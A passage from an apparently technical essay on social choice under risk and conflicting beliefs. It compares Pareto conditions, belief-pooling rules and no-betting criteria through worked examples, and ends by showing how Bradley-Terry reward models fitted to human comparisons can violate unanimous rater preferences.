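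In Mahtani's example, a doctor expects two patients, Alice and Belinda, and has one dose of medicine. A full dose gives a patient a utility of 10, half a dose gives 4, and no medicine gives 0. The receptionist reports that Ms Smith has arrived and Ms Jones will be late. The doctor doesn't know which patient has which surname and thinks Ms Smith is equally likely to be Alice or Belinda. The table shows the expected utilities calculated from the doctor's probabilities.

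| | Alice | Belinda | Ms Smith | Ms Jones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full dose for the first to arrive | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Half a dose each | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Giving the full dose to the first patient to arrive improves both patients' prospects if the doctor thinks of them as Alice and Belinda, but worsens one patient's prospects if she thinks of the same two people as Ms Smith and Ms Jones. So we can't clearly apply ex ante Pareto until we say which names to use.

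The problem arises in almost every case that involves uncertainty. In the wide and narrow gambles, we could call whoever loses the coin toss "the loser". The loser gets 9 from the wide gamble and 25 from the narrow one, so under this description preferences are no longer unanimous. Teresa reached a similar result by imagining fully informed guardians.

Insisting on ordinary names would not help, because anyone can invent a name for the loser. Mahtani adds that we might learn a great deal about this person, and even see photographs, without learning whether the person is Ann or Bob. She also thinks treating one set of names as the right one would be a moral choice, and considers two ways to avoid making it.

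We could say that a policy is better whenever some way of naming people makes it better for all of them. Ex ante Pareto then turns into utilitarianism in almost every realistic case. Suppose a policy gives six people utilities of 6, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and someone has rolled a die out of sight. We can let the first name refer to the person whose place on the list matches the roll, the second name to the next person, and so on, going back to the top after the sixth person. Each name is equally likely to refer to any of the six, so the expected utility under each name is 2, a sixth of the total. Any policy with a larger total is therefore better for everyone under these names.

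Mahtani prefers to apply the Pareto condition only when every way of naming people gives the same verdict. This weaker condition still applies when everyone gets the same outcome. If Harry and Ian will both get 9 or both get 0, at even odds, each expects 4.5 under any name, so society must prefer this gamble to a certain 4 each. A planner who adds the square roots of people's amounts violates the condition, because her expected total is 3 for the gamble and 4 for the safe option.

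But this reading greatly weakens the condition. Suppose that only Martha faces the gamble and Neil has 15 whatever happens. Society would seem to have every reason to follow Martha's preference. Now let a new name refer to Neil if Martha would win and to Martha if she would lose. The expected value for the person with this name is 7.5 under the gamble and 9.5 under the safe option, so the condition no longer applies. It seems strange that Neil's presence should make this difference when the choice doesn't affect him.

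The problem is less severe when a designer collects people's own preferences instead of calculating expected utilities for them. If Alice knows that she arrived first, she will ask for the full dose and Belinda will object, so they will disagree. If neither knows who arrived first, they may agree. A designer who calculates for them should check whether the verdict changes when the records list people by order of arrival instead of by name.

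### Keeping the condition for shared risks

Fleurbaey published the final form of his compromise in 2010. It keeps statewise dominance and requires society to respect unanimous strict preferences when the outcomes are certain, or when everyone has the same utility as everyone else in each state, so that the risk creates no inequality.

Together with continuity, these requirements determine the whole rule once we know how society ranks outcomes that are certain. For each outcome, we find the utility that would be as good for society if everyone had it. A planner who adds the square roots of people's utilities finds it by averaging the roots and squaring the result. The outcome (9, 81) has roots 3 and 9, which average 6, so it is as good as 36 for each person. For (25, 64), the roots average 6.5, so it is as good as 42.25 for each.

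We then replace the outcome in each state with its equal counterpart. By statewise dominance, the new prospect is as good as the original. Everyone now faces the same risk, so society has to rank prospects as each person would, by the expected value of these numbers. The table compares this rule with one that takes the expected sum of square roots.

| | Each person expects | Expected sum of square roots | Fleurbaey's rule |
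|---|---|---|---|
| Wide gamble: one gets 9, the other 81 | 45 | 12 | 36 |
| Narrow gamble: one gets 25, the other 64 | 44.5 | 13 | 42.25 |
| Shared gamble: both get 9 or both get 81 | 45 | 12 | 45 |
| Both get 44.5 for certain | 44.5 | 13.34 | 44.5 |

Both rules rank the narrow gamble above the wide one, although Ann and Bob prefer the wide one. The rules differ on the last two rows. Ann and Bob both prefer the shared gamble to 44.5 for certain. Fleurbaey's rule also ranks the shared gamble higher, but the sum of square roots ranks it lower. Fleurbaey considers it paternalistic to overrule Ann and Bob here, because the shared gamble can't create any inequality for the planner to worry about.

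The drawback is that we can't always use his rule to evaluate a choice without knowing how well off unaffected people are. Suppose Ann can have a utility of 4 for certain or an even chance of 9 or 0, and she prefers the gamble. Carol died a century ago, so the choice doesn't affect her. If Carol's utility was 0, the gamble scores 1.125 and the safe option 1, so the rule agrees with Ann. If Carol's utility was 16, the gamble scores 8.125 and the safe option 9, so the rule goes against Ann's preference. Leaving out the dead wouldn't solve the problem, because it also arises with living people whom the choice doesn't affect.

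Mongin and Pivato point out that the rule doesn't meet Diamond's objection either. When it uses square roots, giving Ann the prize and tossing a coin for it both score 0.25. Some economists have therefore tried to reward both equal chances and equal outcomes. Elchanan Ben-Porath, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler take several sets of weights for people and states, calculate the weighted average of utilities under each set, and use the lowest average as the option's score. In the next table, the scores in the third column use weights from Mongin and Pivato's example.

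| | Quadratic rule (A + B + AB) | Lowest weighted average | Fleurbaey's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give Ann the prize | 1 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| Toss for the prize | 1.25 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| Toss so that both win or both lose | 1.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Only the third column ranks the options as someone with both concerns would want. But Fleurbaey objects that such compromises combine the drawbacks of the views they mix. If we raise both people's utilities by 0.05 in each state of the ordinary toss, both prefer it to the toss in which they win or lose together, but it still scores lower, at 0.45. If we instead raise both utilities by 0.05 in the outright gift, its result is better in every state than that of the ordinary toss, but it still scores lower, at 0.35. The compromise therefore violates ex ante Pareto in the first case and statewise dominance in the second. A designer with both concerns seems better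 off using Fleurbaey's rule and recording in the outcomes whether each person had a fair chance, although someone must then decide how much such a chance is worth.

### What people's choices can show

We could also ask people how they would divide risks between others. Health economists do this to measure how much total health people would give up for a more equal distribution. Healthcare Economist's *Inequality aversion and option value* (2025) describes a review of these methods by Hansen, Kjær and Gyrd-Hansen. The review distinguishes inequality in outcomes from inequality in access to care. Researchers can measure people's dislike of unequal outcomes by having them act as decision-makers for society.

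A single choice rarely reveals a person's reasons. Someone who chooses the narrow gamble over the wide one on behalf of two strangers may dislike unequal outcomes, or she may be cautious with other people's well-being. To find out which, we can also offer her a choice between the shared gamble and a certain 44.5 for each stranger. She will take the certain option if she is merely cautious, but if she objects only to inequality, she should accept the shared gamble, as Fleurbaey's rule does.

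Choosing to toss a coin to decide which of two strangers gets a prize is similarly ambiguous, because the choice fits two views of why a toss is fair. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve, following the philosopher David Wasserman, distinguish the view that a toss is fair because it gives each person an equal chance, which is itself valuable, from the view that it is fair only because it prevents favoritism. On the second view, an official whom everyone knows to be impartial has no reason to toss.

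Even a clear result wouldn't settle what society ought to do. Adler and Sanchirico acknowledge that people and governments often violate the sure-thing principle, but they ask how officials should behave. We can still learn from people's choices whether philosophers' intuitions about fairness are widely shared. If most people changed their answers after someone explained the consequences, we would also have reason to trust the original intuition less.

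People's choices for themselves can matter more directly, because they may remove the conflict. We assumed that Ann's and Bob's utilities depend only on their own shares, which is why both prefer the wide gamble. If both dislike inequality enough to prefer the narrow gamble, ex ante Pareto favors it too, as long as the condition applies to their actual preferences. The conflict returns if the designer applies the condition only to each person's own well-being or ignores preferences about other people's shares.

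## Choosing a weaker condition when beliefs differ

Fleurbaey's rule keeps the Pareto condition only for risks that create no inequality. When people disagree about the facts, a designer can similarly restrict the condition to agreements that don't depend on conflicting beliefs. Economists have proposed several such restrictions, which differ in how much people must agree on.

The two channels can be used to test a proposed restriction of the Pareto condition. Ann and Bob, who give a wet summer probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, would both favor digging either channel, but the good channel adds 10 to their total utility in any weather and the bad one subtracts 5. A useful restriction should at least not require society to dig the bad channel.

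### Agreeing on the reasons

Mongin tentatively proposes that a shared preference between prospects binds society if and only if people also agree on the probability and utility rankings behind it. Ann and Bob agree on neither ranking, so this principle gives society no reason to dig either channel.

This restriction blocks the proof of the impossibility theorem, because the proof has to apply the Pareto condition to at least one genuine agreement and at least one spurious one. Mongin says a non-dictatorial rule then exists. But when there are more than two outcomes, agreeing on rankings may not be enough. Suppose Ann and Bob can plant ferns, which thrive in a wet summer and die in a dry one, or shrubs, which survive either way. Both think a wet summer is more likely, but Ann gives it a probability of 0.6 and Bob 0.9.

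| | Thriving ferns | Shrubs | Dead ferns | Expected utility of ferns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Bob | 10 | 8 | 0 | 9 |
| Sum | 11 | 8.5 | 0 | 8.25 at a probability of 0.75 |

Ann and Bob agree on both rankings, and both prefer the ferns. But a society that averages their probabilities and adds their utilities prefers the shrubs, by 8.5 to 8.25. A designer who wants to use Mongin's principle would have to specify more precisely how closely people's reasons must match.

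Mongin himself gives up the principle for a different reason. The principle also restricts society's beliefs. Suppose Ann and Bob both think rain is more likely than not, and both would rather receive bananas than coconuts. They then both prefer getting bananas if it rains and coconuts if it doesn't over the reverse bet. Because they agree on both which outcome is more likely and which fruit is better, society must share this preference. If society follows expected utility and prefers them to have bananas, it must think rain is more likely than not. In general, whenever everyone thinks an event is more likely than not, society must think so too.

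Mongin has a counterexample to this. Suppose an urn contains 90 black balls and 10 white ones. Ann and Bob each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. An observer asks each whether the number of white balls drawn is more likely to be even (0 or 2) or odd. Someone who drew a black ball thinks the number is even with probability 0.9, and someone who drew a white ball thinks so with probability 0.1. If both answer "odd", the observer can infer that both drew white balls, so she knows that the number is 2 and both are wrong.

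If Ann and Bob hear each other's answers, they can make the same inference and will change their minds. But Mongin conjectures that for any fixed number of rounds of this, a more complicated example would still mislead the observer. Society can safely adopt a shared belief only once people have nothing left to learn from each other's opinions.

### Agreeing on the probabilities

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, apply their condition to two options only if everyone gives the same probability to each possible result of each option, though tastes may differ. If everyone is indifferent between two such options, society must be indifferent too.

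The condition covers a fair coin toss for a banana, because Ann and Bob both give each result a probability of 0.5, even though they prefer opposite results. It doesn't cover the duel. Suppose each gentleman has a utility of 1 if he wins, 0 if there is no duel and −5 if he loses. Each will fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 5/6, so if both are willing to fight, their probabilities must differ. The condition doesn't cover the channels either, because Ann and Bob disagree about the weather.

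Suppose the individuals and society all maximize expected utility, with events as finely divisible as Savage's axioms require. The condition then holds exactly when society's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities and its probabilities are a weighted sum of individual probabilities, with the belief weights summing to 1. The first part is Harsanyi's theorem, applied to options whose probabilities everyone agrees on. The second part is more surprising, because a condition on only these options also constrains society's beliefs about disputed events.

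Two disputed events can be combined into one that people agree about. Suppose Ann gives a wet summer a probability of 0.6 and an early frost 0.4, and Bob gives them 0.4 and 0.6. A fair coin decides which of the two events they bet on, and if that event happens they both receive bananas. Both think this bet has a 0.5 chance of success, so both are indifferent between it and the reverse bet. Society must therefore be indifferent too. If society considers the coin fair and independent of the weather, its probabilities for a wet summer and an early frost must sum to 1. Linear pooling meets this requirement. For example, with a weight of 0.75 on Ann's beliefs, society's probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45.

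The weights on beliefs can differ from the weights on utilities, so a designer could give Ann's forecasts more weight because she is a meteorologist, while counting her interests and Bob's equally. The theorem also allows negative weights and dictatorship, so a designer who wants everyone to count has to add stronger requirements. With equal weights on utilities, the rule favors the good channel and rejects the bad one, even though the restricted condition applies to neither.

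### What averaging leaves out

Linear pooling goes wrong when people's beliefs rest on information they haven't shared. The following story is based on a numerical example from Mongin and Pivato. A gas pipe crosses Ann and Bob's land at the left end, in the middle or at the right end. At first, they both think it is almost certainly at one of the ends. Ann then digs at the right end and finds no pipe, and Bob digs at the left end and finds none.

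| Probability that the pipe is | On the left | In the middle | On the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann and Bob at first | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Ann after digging | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Bob after digging | 0 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Average after digging | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.48 |

The two discoveries together show that the pipe is in the middle, but the average gives this a probability of only 0.04. Suppose Ann and Bob can dig either one pond in the middle, which succeeds unless it hits the pipe, or two small ponds at the ends, which succeed only if the pipe is in the middle. Success has a utility of 100 for both of them, and failure has a utility of 0. Each expects 96 from the single pond and 4 from the small ones. Because they give the same probability to every result, the strict Pareto condition for shared probabilities applies, and society must prefer the single pond even though it is certain to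 hit the pipe.

Multiplying the probabilities instead of averaging them gives the right answer here, because only the middle has a positive probability for both people. But in the urn example, where Ann and Bob both give an even total a probability of 0.1, multiplying lowers it to about 0.01, although the total is certain to be even. No formula that uses only their final probabilities can always be right, because if Ann and Bob had both taken 0.1 from the same reliable forecast, 0.1 would be correct.

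The designer therefore needs to know where people's beliefs come from, or to let people exchange information before they state their preferences. A designer who surveys everyone separately is especially likely to miss what could be learned from the answers together.

### Looking for a belief that would justify the change

Requiring people to use the same probabilities excludes many useful trades. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) instead defines one option as dominating another if everyone prefers it and there is some single belief under which everyone would still prefer it, even if nobody holds that belief.

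We can apply the test to the farmer who sells her wheat before the harvest. Suppose her crop will fetch either $16,000 or $4,000, and a merchant offers her $9,000 now. Her utility is the square root of her income in thousands of dollars, and the merchant cares only about his expected profit. She gives the high price a probability of 0.3 and he gives it 0.6.

| Probability of the high price | Farmer's expected utility from waiting | Farmer's utility from selling now | Merchant's expected profit |
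|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (farmer's belief) | 2.6 | 3 | −$1,400 |
| 0.45 (a possible shared belief) | 2.9 | 3 | $400 |
| 0.6 (merchant's belief) | 3.2 | 3 | $2,200 |

They both want the sale, and it passes the test because any probability between 5/12 and 1/2 would justify it for both of them.

An example of a bet that fails comes from *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, 2012). The economists Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson disagree about whether a pillow has a natural or an artificial filling. Joe is 90% sure it is natural, and Bob is 90% sure it is artificial. They bet $100, but to settle the bet they have to cut the pillow open and split the $50 cost of replacing it. Each expects to gain 0.9 × $100 − 0.1 × $100 − $25 = $55. But Joe can expect to gain only if the probability of natural filling is above 0.625, and Bob only if it is below 0.375,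 so there is no single belief under which both expect to gain. Together, Joe and Bob are certain to lose $50.

The good channel also passes the no-betting test, and the bad one fails. But because the shared belief can be anything, a small change to the example makes the bad channel pass. Suppose Ann and Bob each give a 1% chance to a freak flood, in which the bad channel would benefit each of them by 1, and keep the same odds between the other two kinds of summer. Each still expects to gain about 2, so both want the channel. Both would also gain if the flood were certain, so the channel passes the test, even though they have a 99% chance of losing 5 in total. A society that averages their beliefs and weights their utilities equally will reject it. The test is therefore safer as a minimum standard for calling a change an improvement than as a requirement on the whole social ranking.

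Brunnermeier and colleagues' 2014 paper, which has the same title as the earlier slides, avoids this problem by considering only weighted averages of people's actual beliefs. An allocation is inefficient under a given belief if, judged by that belief, some alternative would be better for someone and worse for nobody. It is belief-neutral inefficient if it is inefficient under every weighted average of people's beliefs, and belief-neutral efficient if it is inefficient under none.

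The pillow bet is belief-neutral inefficient. If we use Joe's belief for both people, Joe expects to gain $55 and Bob expects to lose $105. They would both do better if Bob gave Joe $80 and they left the pillow alone. A similar payment would work for any other average of their beliefs, because the bet always wastes $50. If they could check the filling for free, the bet would waste nothing, so it would not be inefficient for two people who care only about expected money. But it would still fail the no-betting test, since no shared belief would make both of them expect to win.

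This criterion doesn't rank every pair of options. A planner can use it to reject wasteful speculation, but not to choose between two efficient allocations that favor different people. *Robust Social Planning* (2025) builds on this work and studies which belief a planner should select if she worries that the individuals' own beliefs are distorted.

Billot and Qu introduced Exchange Pareto, a stricter relative of the no-betting test, in 2021, and Kurata and Nakamura (2025) discuss it in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*. It applies only if everyone would find the option at least as good as the alternative under each person's beliefs. The good channel passes because Ann would still expect to gain 2 if she used Bob's probability, and so would Bob if he used hers. The wheat sale fails because the farmer would rather wait if she had the merchant's belief.

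If society follows expected utility and there are two outcomes that everyone strictly ranks the same way, Exchange Pareto holds exactly when society uses a weighted sum of people's utilities and a weighted average of their beliefs (linear pooling), with no negative weights. Society's expected gain is then a weighted average of everyone's expected gains, calculated under each person's beliefs in turn, so it can't be negative if none of these gains are.

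| Does the agreement bind society? | Shared probabilities | No-betting | Exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good channel | No | Yes | Yes |
| Bad channel, without the flood | No | No | No |
| Wheat sale | No | Yes | No |
| Pillow bet | No | No | No |
| Single pond over the pipe | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All three conditions give the wrong answer in the last row. They test for beliefs that conflict over which option is better, but Ann's and Bob's beliefs both favor the single pond. The mistake shows up only when someone combines their evidence.

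Gilboa and Samuelson, in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, argue that the no-betting test may also be too strict for people who don't have precise probabilities. Suppose Ann will receive 20 if the summer is wet and Bob will receive 20 if it is dry, and they could agree to take 9 each after paying a lawyer. Both treat every probability of a wet summer from 0.1 to 0.9 as possible and judge options by their lowest expected value. Without the agreement, that value is 2 for each of them, so both want the agreement. But with a single probability, Ann would want it only if a wet summer had a probability below 0.45, and Bob only if it was above 0.55. No single probability would make both want it, so the agreement fails the test, although it is more like insurance than a bet.

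### When people reserve judgment

Someone without precise probabilities could also decline to rank some options. Suppose Ann thinks the probability of a wet summer is between 0.45 and 0.7, and Bob thinks it is between 0.3 and 0.55. Each considers one option at least as good as another only if its expected utility is at least as high at every probability in their range. If neither option meets this condition, they leave the two unranked.

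They still agree on the good channel, because each expects to gain from it at every probability in their own range. But Ann would want the bad channel only if she were sure the probability was above 5/9, and Bob only if he were sure it was below 4/9. Neither is sure, so they no longer agree to dig it. Their ranges overlap, for example at 0.5, and any change that both people want must benefit both of them at every probability in the overlap.

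In 2016 Danan, Gajdos, Tallon and Brian Hill proved a general result of this kind, which Kurata and Nakamura restate. Suppose that for each person there are two outcomes such that only that person prefers one to the other. The full Pareto condition then requires society to use a weighted sum of utilities and to consider possible only probabilities that are in the range of every person with a positive weight. In the example, society's range must lie between 0.45 and 0.55. If the ranges don't overlap, society has to give somebody no weight, as it did when Ann was sure of 0.6 and Bob of 0.4.

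Danan and his coauthors also proposed a weaker condition, common-taste Pareto, for groups whose ranges of probabilities don't overlap. It applies to two options only if everyone ranks their possible outcomes, and lotteries over those outcomes, the same way. Society still adds utilities, but its range can now include any weighted average of probabilities that the individuals consider possible. This extends linear pooling to imprecise beliefs.

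A similar result holds for uncertainty about tastes. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, represent each person by a set of utility functions instead of a set of probabilities, because people are sometimes undecided and because a planner may have only partial evidence about their preferences. The planner might know, for instance, only that Ann's utility for an apple is between 0.3 and 0.5. If society finds one lottery at least as good as another whenever everyone does, then, apart from a technical qualification, each of society's utility functions is a weighted sum of one function from each person's set.

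Pareto indifference alone even allows society to add one of Bob's possible utility functions and subtract another, so that it partly favors him and partly works against him. This is possible because Bob is indifferent between two lotteries only if all his utility functions rank them equally, which may never happen. A designer working with incomplete rankings therefore has more reason than usual to impose the stronger condition.

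Even the stronger condition lets society ignore people's doubts. If Ann isn't sure whether an apple is worth 0.3 or 0.5 to her, society can use 0.3 and ignore 0.5. Kurata and Nakamura address this with a condition they call Pareto*, which forbids society from finding X at least as good as Y when nobody does. If everyone can rank every pair of options, this amounts to weak Pareto. It is stronger than weak Pareto when some people strictly prefer Y and the rest don't rank the two, because society may no longer conclude that X is at least as good.

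The results for lotteries are encouraging. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2026) assumes that there is a pair of outcomes that every possible utility function of every person ranks the same way. Pareto* then holds exactly when, for every way of choosing one utility function from each person's set, society's set contains some weighted sum of the chosen functions. Society therefore can't discard any combination of these functions, and its set must include any utility function that everyone considers possible. If everyone has the same set and society also satisfies the ordinary Pareto condition, society's set must be the same.

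When beliefs are uncertain, Pareto* brings back spurious unanimity. In Kurata and Nakamura's example, two politicians compare a reform with the status quo, which gives each of them 0. They agree that the first of two states has a probability between 0.2 and 0.8.

| | First state | Second state | Expected utility at 0.2 | Expected utility at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First politician | 30 | −70 | −50 | 10 |
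| Second politician | −70 | 30 | 10 | −50 |
| Sum | −40 | −40 | −40 | −40 |

Each politician would gain from the reform at one end of the range, so neither can judge the status quo to be at least as good as the reform. By Pareto*, society can't judge it so either. But with equal weights, the sum of their utilities is higher under the status quo in both states, so a society that ranks options by that sum violates Pareto*. The politicians share the same range of probabilities, but their doubts about the status quo depend on different probabilities within it.

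Kurata and Nakamura prove that Pareto* almost always leads to dictatorship here, meaning that one person's tastes decide everything. Society can give weight to several people's tastes only if those people all have the same single probability. The proof again assumes that for each person some pair of outcomes matters to that person alone.

Limiting Pareto* to cases in which people have the same tastes avoids this result. Suppose the reform now gives both politicians 30 in the first state and −70 in the second, so it breaks even when the first state has a probability of 0.7. One politician thinks that probability is between 0.6 and 0.8, and the other thinks it is between 0.2 and 0.3. Neither is prepared to say the reform is at least as good as the status quo. Common-taste Pareto would still let society settle on 0.8 and adopt the reform. Common-taste Pareto* forbids this because it requires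 society to consider some weighted average of each combination of the individuals' possible beliefs. For 0.6 and 0.3, that average lies between the two, and the reform is worse than the status quo at any such probability.

A designer who needs a complete ranking may not be able to satisfy this condition. In this example, a society with a single probability can satisfy it with any value from 0.3 to 0.6. But if both politicians had the range from 0.2 to 0.8, no single value would work, because society would have to consider both 0.2 and 0.8. If neither politician could compare two options, Pareto* would forbid society to call either one at least as good as the other. Pareto* therefore suits a planner who can postpone a decision or report that the evidence is inconclusive, but not one who always has to choose.

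### Respecting agreement only about outcomes

The simplest response to conflicting beliefs is to drop the Pareto condition for prospects and keep only ex post Pareto. Society then derives its utilities for outcomes from individual utilities and ranks prospects by expected utility, using its own probabilities. If it weights Ann and Bob equally, it digs the good channel and rejects the bad one.

Mongin objects that this approach doesn't say where society's probability should come from. In the pipe example, leaving this open is an advantage because an observer can combine the two discoveries instead of averaging opinions. But the approach doesn't let her ignore what people want before they know the outcome, though its supporters sometimes suggest it does. In the urn example, she learns that the total is even only by working out Ann's and Bob's beliefs, and one way to do this is to see which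 bets they prefer.

A more serious objection, which Mongin and Pivato credit to Hild, Jeffrey and Risse, is that what counts as an outcome depends on how finely we describe the world. For example, how good "a wet summer with a channel" is for Ann may depend on when the first frost comes. If we add the date of the frost to the description, the old outcome becomes an uncertain prospect, about which people may again disagree. Hild, Jeffrey and Risse describe an observer who keeps changing her mind between the same two options as she refines her description.

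We can construct such a case by extending the bad channel. Suppose Ann gives an early frost a probability of 0.4 and Bob gives it 0.6, whether the summer is wet or dry. In a wet summer, the channel gives Ann and Bob (50, −45) if the frost is early and (0, 5) if it is late. Ann's expected utility is then 0.4 × 50 = 20, and Bob's is 0.6 × (−45) + 0.4 × 5 = −25. In a dry summer, the channel gives them (5, 0) if the frost is early and (−45, 50) if it is late, so Ann's expected utility is −25 and Bob's is 20. These are the same expected utilities as in the original example.

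| What the observer treats as the outcome | Utilities (Ann, Bob) | Sum | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a channel | (2, 2) | 4 | Dig |
| There is a channel, and the summer is wet or dry | (20, −25) or (−25, 20) | −5 | Don't dig |
| The frost is also early or late | (50, −45), (0, 5), (5, 0) or (−45, 50) | 5 | Dig |

A fourth detail could reverse the verdict again. Ann and Bob each expect to gain 2 at every level of description, so their own preferences don't change and ex ante Pareto gives the same result each time.

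The observer could avoid changing her mind by using her own beliefs at every level. If she gives an early frost a probability of 0.5, a wet summer with a channel is worth 25 to Ann and −20 to Bob, for a total of 5, as in the finest description. But this replaces Ann's and Bob's own utilities for that outcome, which ex post Pareto requires her to respect. She can stop refining the description only when it is so complete that nobody's utility depends on further disputed facts. Mongin finds the objection powerful because he doubts that outcomes are ever final in this sense.

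Linear pooling faces the same objection, because it also separates beliefs about events from utilities for outcomes. With equal weights on utilities, a society that pools Ann's and Bob's beliefs rejects the bad channel if it considers only the weather, but digs it if it also considers the frost. In practice, a designer has to choose the level of detail before seeing the options, and it seems sensible to include any dispute in which people have large opposing stakes.

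A designer who needs a complete ranking will probably do best to let people share their evidence, pool the beliefs that still differ, and then add up utilities. This method respects every agreement that would survive an exchange of beliefs. The no-betting and belief-neutral tests are more useful to a regulator who judges trades one at a time and can leave some unranked.

| Condition | When agreement binds | Resulting rule | Known failure |
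|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed reasons | People share the probability and utility rankings behind their preference | Linear pooling of beliefs | The urn; too vague with three or more outcomes |
| Shared probabilities | Everyone gives each result the same probability | Weighted sum of utilities and linear pooling | The pipe; weights may be negative |
| No-betting Pareto | Some single belief would justify the change for everyone | A test for changes, not a full ranking | Accepts beliefs that nobody holds; may reject insurance |
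| Belief-neutral efficiency | The verdict is the same under every average of people's beliefs | An incomplete ranking | Doesn't choose between efficient allocations |
| Exchange Pareto | The change is good for everyone under everyone's beliefs | Weighted sum and linear pooling, with no negative weights | The pipe; doesn't support the wheat sale |
| Full Pareto with ranges of beliefs | Everyone is sure the option is at least as good | Weighted sum; society's range lies within the overlap | Somebody gets no weight if the ranges don't overlap |
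| Common-taste Pareto | As above, and people have the same tastes about the possible outcomes | Weighted sum; society's beliefs are averages of individual ones | Society can ignore people's doubts |
| Pareto* | Nobody finds the option at least as good | Usually dictatorship of tastes | Spurious unanimity even when people have the same range |
| Common-taste Pareto* | As above, and people have the same tastes about the possible outcomes | Weighted sum; society considers every combination of beliefs | Often rules out a complete ranking |
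| Ex post Pareto | People agree about final outcomes | Society's utility depends on individual utilities; its probability is left open | Finer descriptions can reverse the verdict |

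## Testing a reward model for violations of unanimity

When people's beliefs conflict, a designer may have good reason to overrule a preference they all share. But the methods developers use to train AI systems can overrule unanimous preferences for no reason, even when people compare finished pieces of text rather than gambles. Few would reject weak Pareto for comparisons of finished text.

### From comparisons to scores

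Developers often refine chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback. The chatbot writes two answers to the same question, and a rater picks the better one. The developers fit a reward model to many such comparisons, which gives every possible answer a score. They then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores.

The standard way to fit a reward model is the Bradley-Terry method, which uses the gap between two answers' scores to predict the share of raters who will prefer the higher-scoring one. A gap of 0 predicts an even split, 0.69 predicts two thirds, and 2.2 predicts 90%. Each comparison adds a penalty, called a loss, which is larger when the scores implied a lower probability for the rater's actual choice. The best fit has the smallest total loss.

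Fitting one score to everyone's comparisons makes sense if raters are judging the same thing and differ only by mistake. But if some want detailed answers and others want short ones, the score combines conflicting preferences, so the reward model is an aggregation rule. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) identifies the rule under ideal conditions, where we know how the whole population compares every pair of answers and each answer can have its own score. The fitted model then ranks answers by the probability that a random rater prefers them to a random alternative. This is equivalent to the points rule, or Borda count. It satisfies weak Pareto, but as in Arrow's club election, the result depends on which other candidates are included, so adding near-copies of one answer can change the scores of the rest.

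The test for unanimity applies weak Pareto to scores. If every rater prefers answer A to answer B, the reward model must score A higher. Every standard voting rule passes this test when it ranks a fixed list of candidates.

### Why a linear reward should pass

A practical reward model has to score answers that no rater has seen, so it calculates each score from a list of numbers, called features, that describe the answer. The simplest version is a linear reward, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Some developers build reward models this way, using a language model to supply the features.

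Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) started this line of research with *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, which proves that a linear reward fitted to comparisons can rank B above A even though every rater prefers A. The proof covers the Bradley–Terry loss and a wide class of similar losses. It assumes that each rater's ranking comes from some linear reward on the same features and that the developers know everyone's complete ranking, so the result isn't caused by missing data or by preferences that a linear reward can't represent.

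The result is surprising because a linear reward that passes the test always exists. If every rater's reward is higher for A than for B, any sum of those rewards with positive weights is also higher for A, and a weighted sum of linear rewards is linear. Copying one rater's reward would also pass. The failure therefore comes from how the method fits a reward to comparisons, not from the limits of linear rewards.

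### Three raters and six answers

Suppose three raters judge answers by their detail and clarity. Ann and Carol value an answer at its detail plus its clarity. Bob dislikes detail and doesn't care about clarity, so he values an answer at minus its detail. There is a long, a medium and a short answer, and each has a second version with slightly less detail. The second version of the short answer is also slightly clearer. We measure both features relative to the original short answer, which has 0 on each.

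| Answer | Detail | Clarity | Value for Ann and Carol | Value for Bob | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 0.936 |
| Long, trimmed | 1.99 | 1 | 2.99 | −1.99 | 0.931 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.480 |
| Medium, trimmed | 0.99 | 1 | 1.99 | −0.99 | 0.475 |
| Short | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Short, edited | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.004 |

All three raters prefer the edited short answer to the original, Ann and Carol because it is clearer and Bob because it has less detail. In every other pair, Ann and Carol prefer the more detailed answer and Bob prefers the less detailed one. The Bradley–Terry fit gives detail a weight of about 0.456 and clarity a weight of about 0.024, so it ranks the edited short answer last, below the original.

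The long, medium and short answers are enough to show why. In each pair, two thirds of the raters prefer the more detailed answer, so the ideal gap would be 0.69. But the gap between long and short is the sum of the other two, so the three gaps can't all be 0.69. The best compromise gives the answers evenly spaced scores of about 0.94, 0.47 and 0. The long and medium answers differ only by one unit of detail, so that unit must be worth about 0.47. The medium and short answers differ by one unit of detail and one of clarity, but the gap between them is also about 0.47, so the unit of clarity must be worth zero.

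Adding the other three answers changes these weights only a little. The edited short answer outscores the original only if clarity has more than half the weight of detail. The raters' agreement about this pair favors a higher weight for clarity, but this is only one of 15 pairs. The two answers are also so similar that ranking them correctly would hardly reduce the loss.

If we added the three raters' rewards, detail would get a weight of 1 and clarity a weight of 2, and the edited answer would score higher than the original. The fitted reward is also a weighted sum of the raters' rewards, but its weights are about 0.012 each for Ann and Carol and −0.432 for Bob. The more Bob likes an answer, the lower it scores, although nobody intended this and his choices counted as much as anyone else's in the fit. Pareto indifference alone would permit a rule with a negative weight.

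Training can magnify even a gap of 0.004. In the ideal case that Halpern and colleagues describe, training multiplies the odds of one answer against another by e^(β × gap), where β measures how strongly the developers train on the reward. With β at 100, the odds of the original short answer against the edited one rise by about half.

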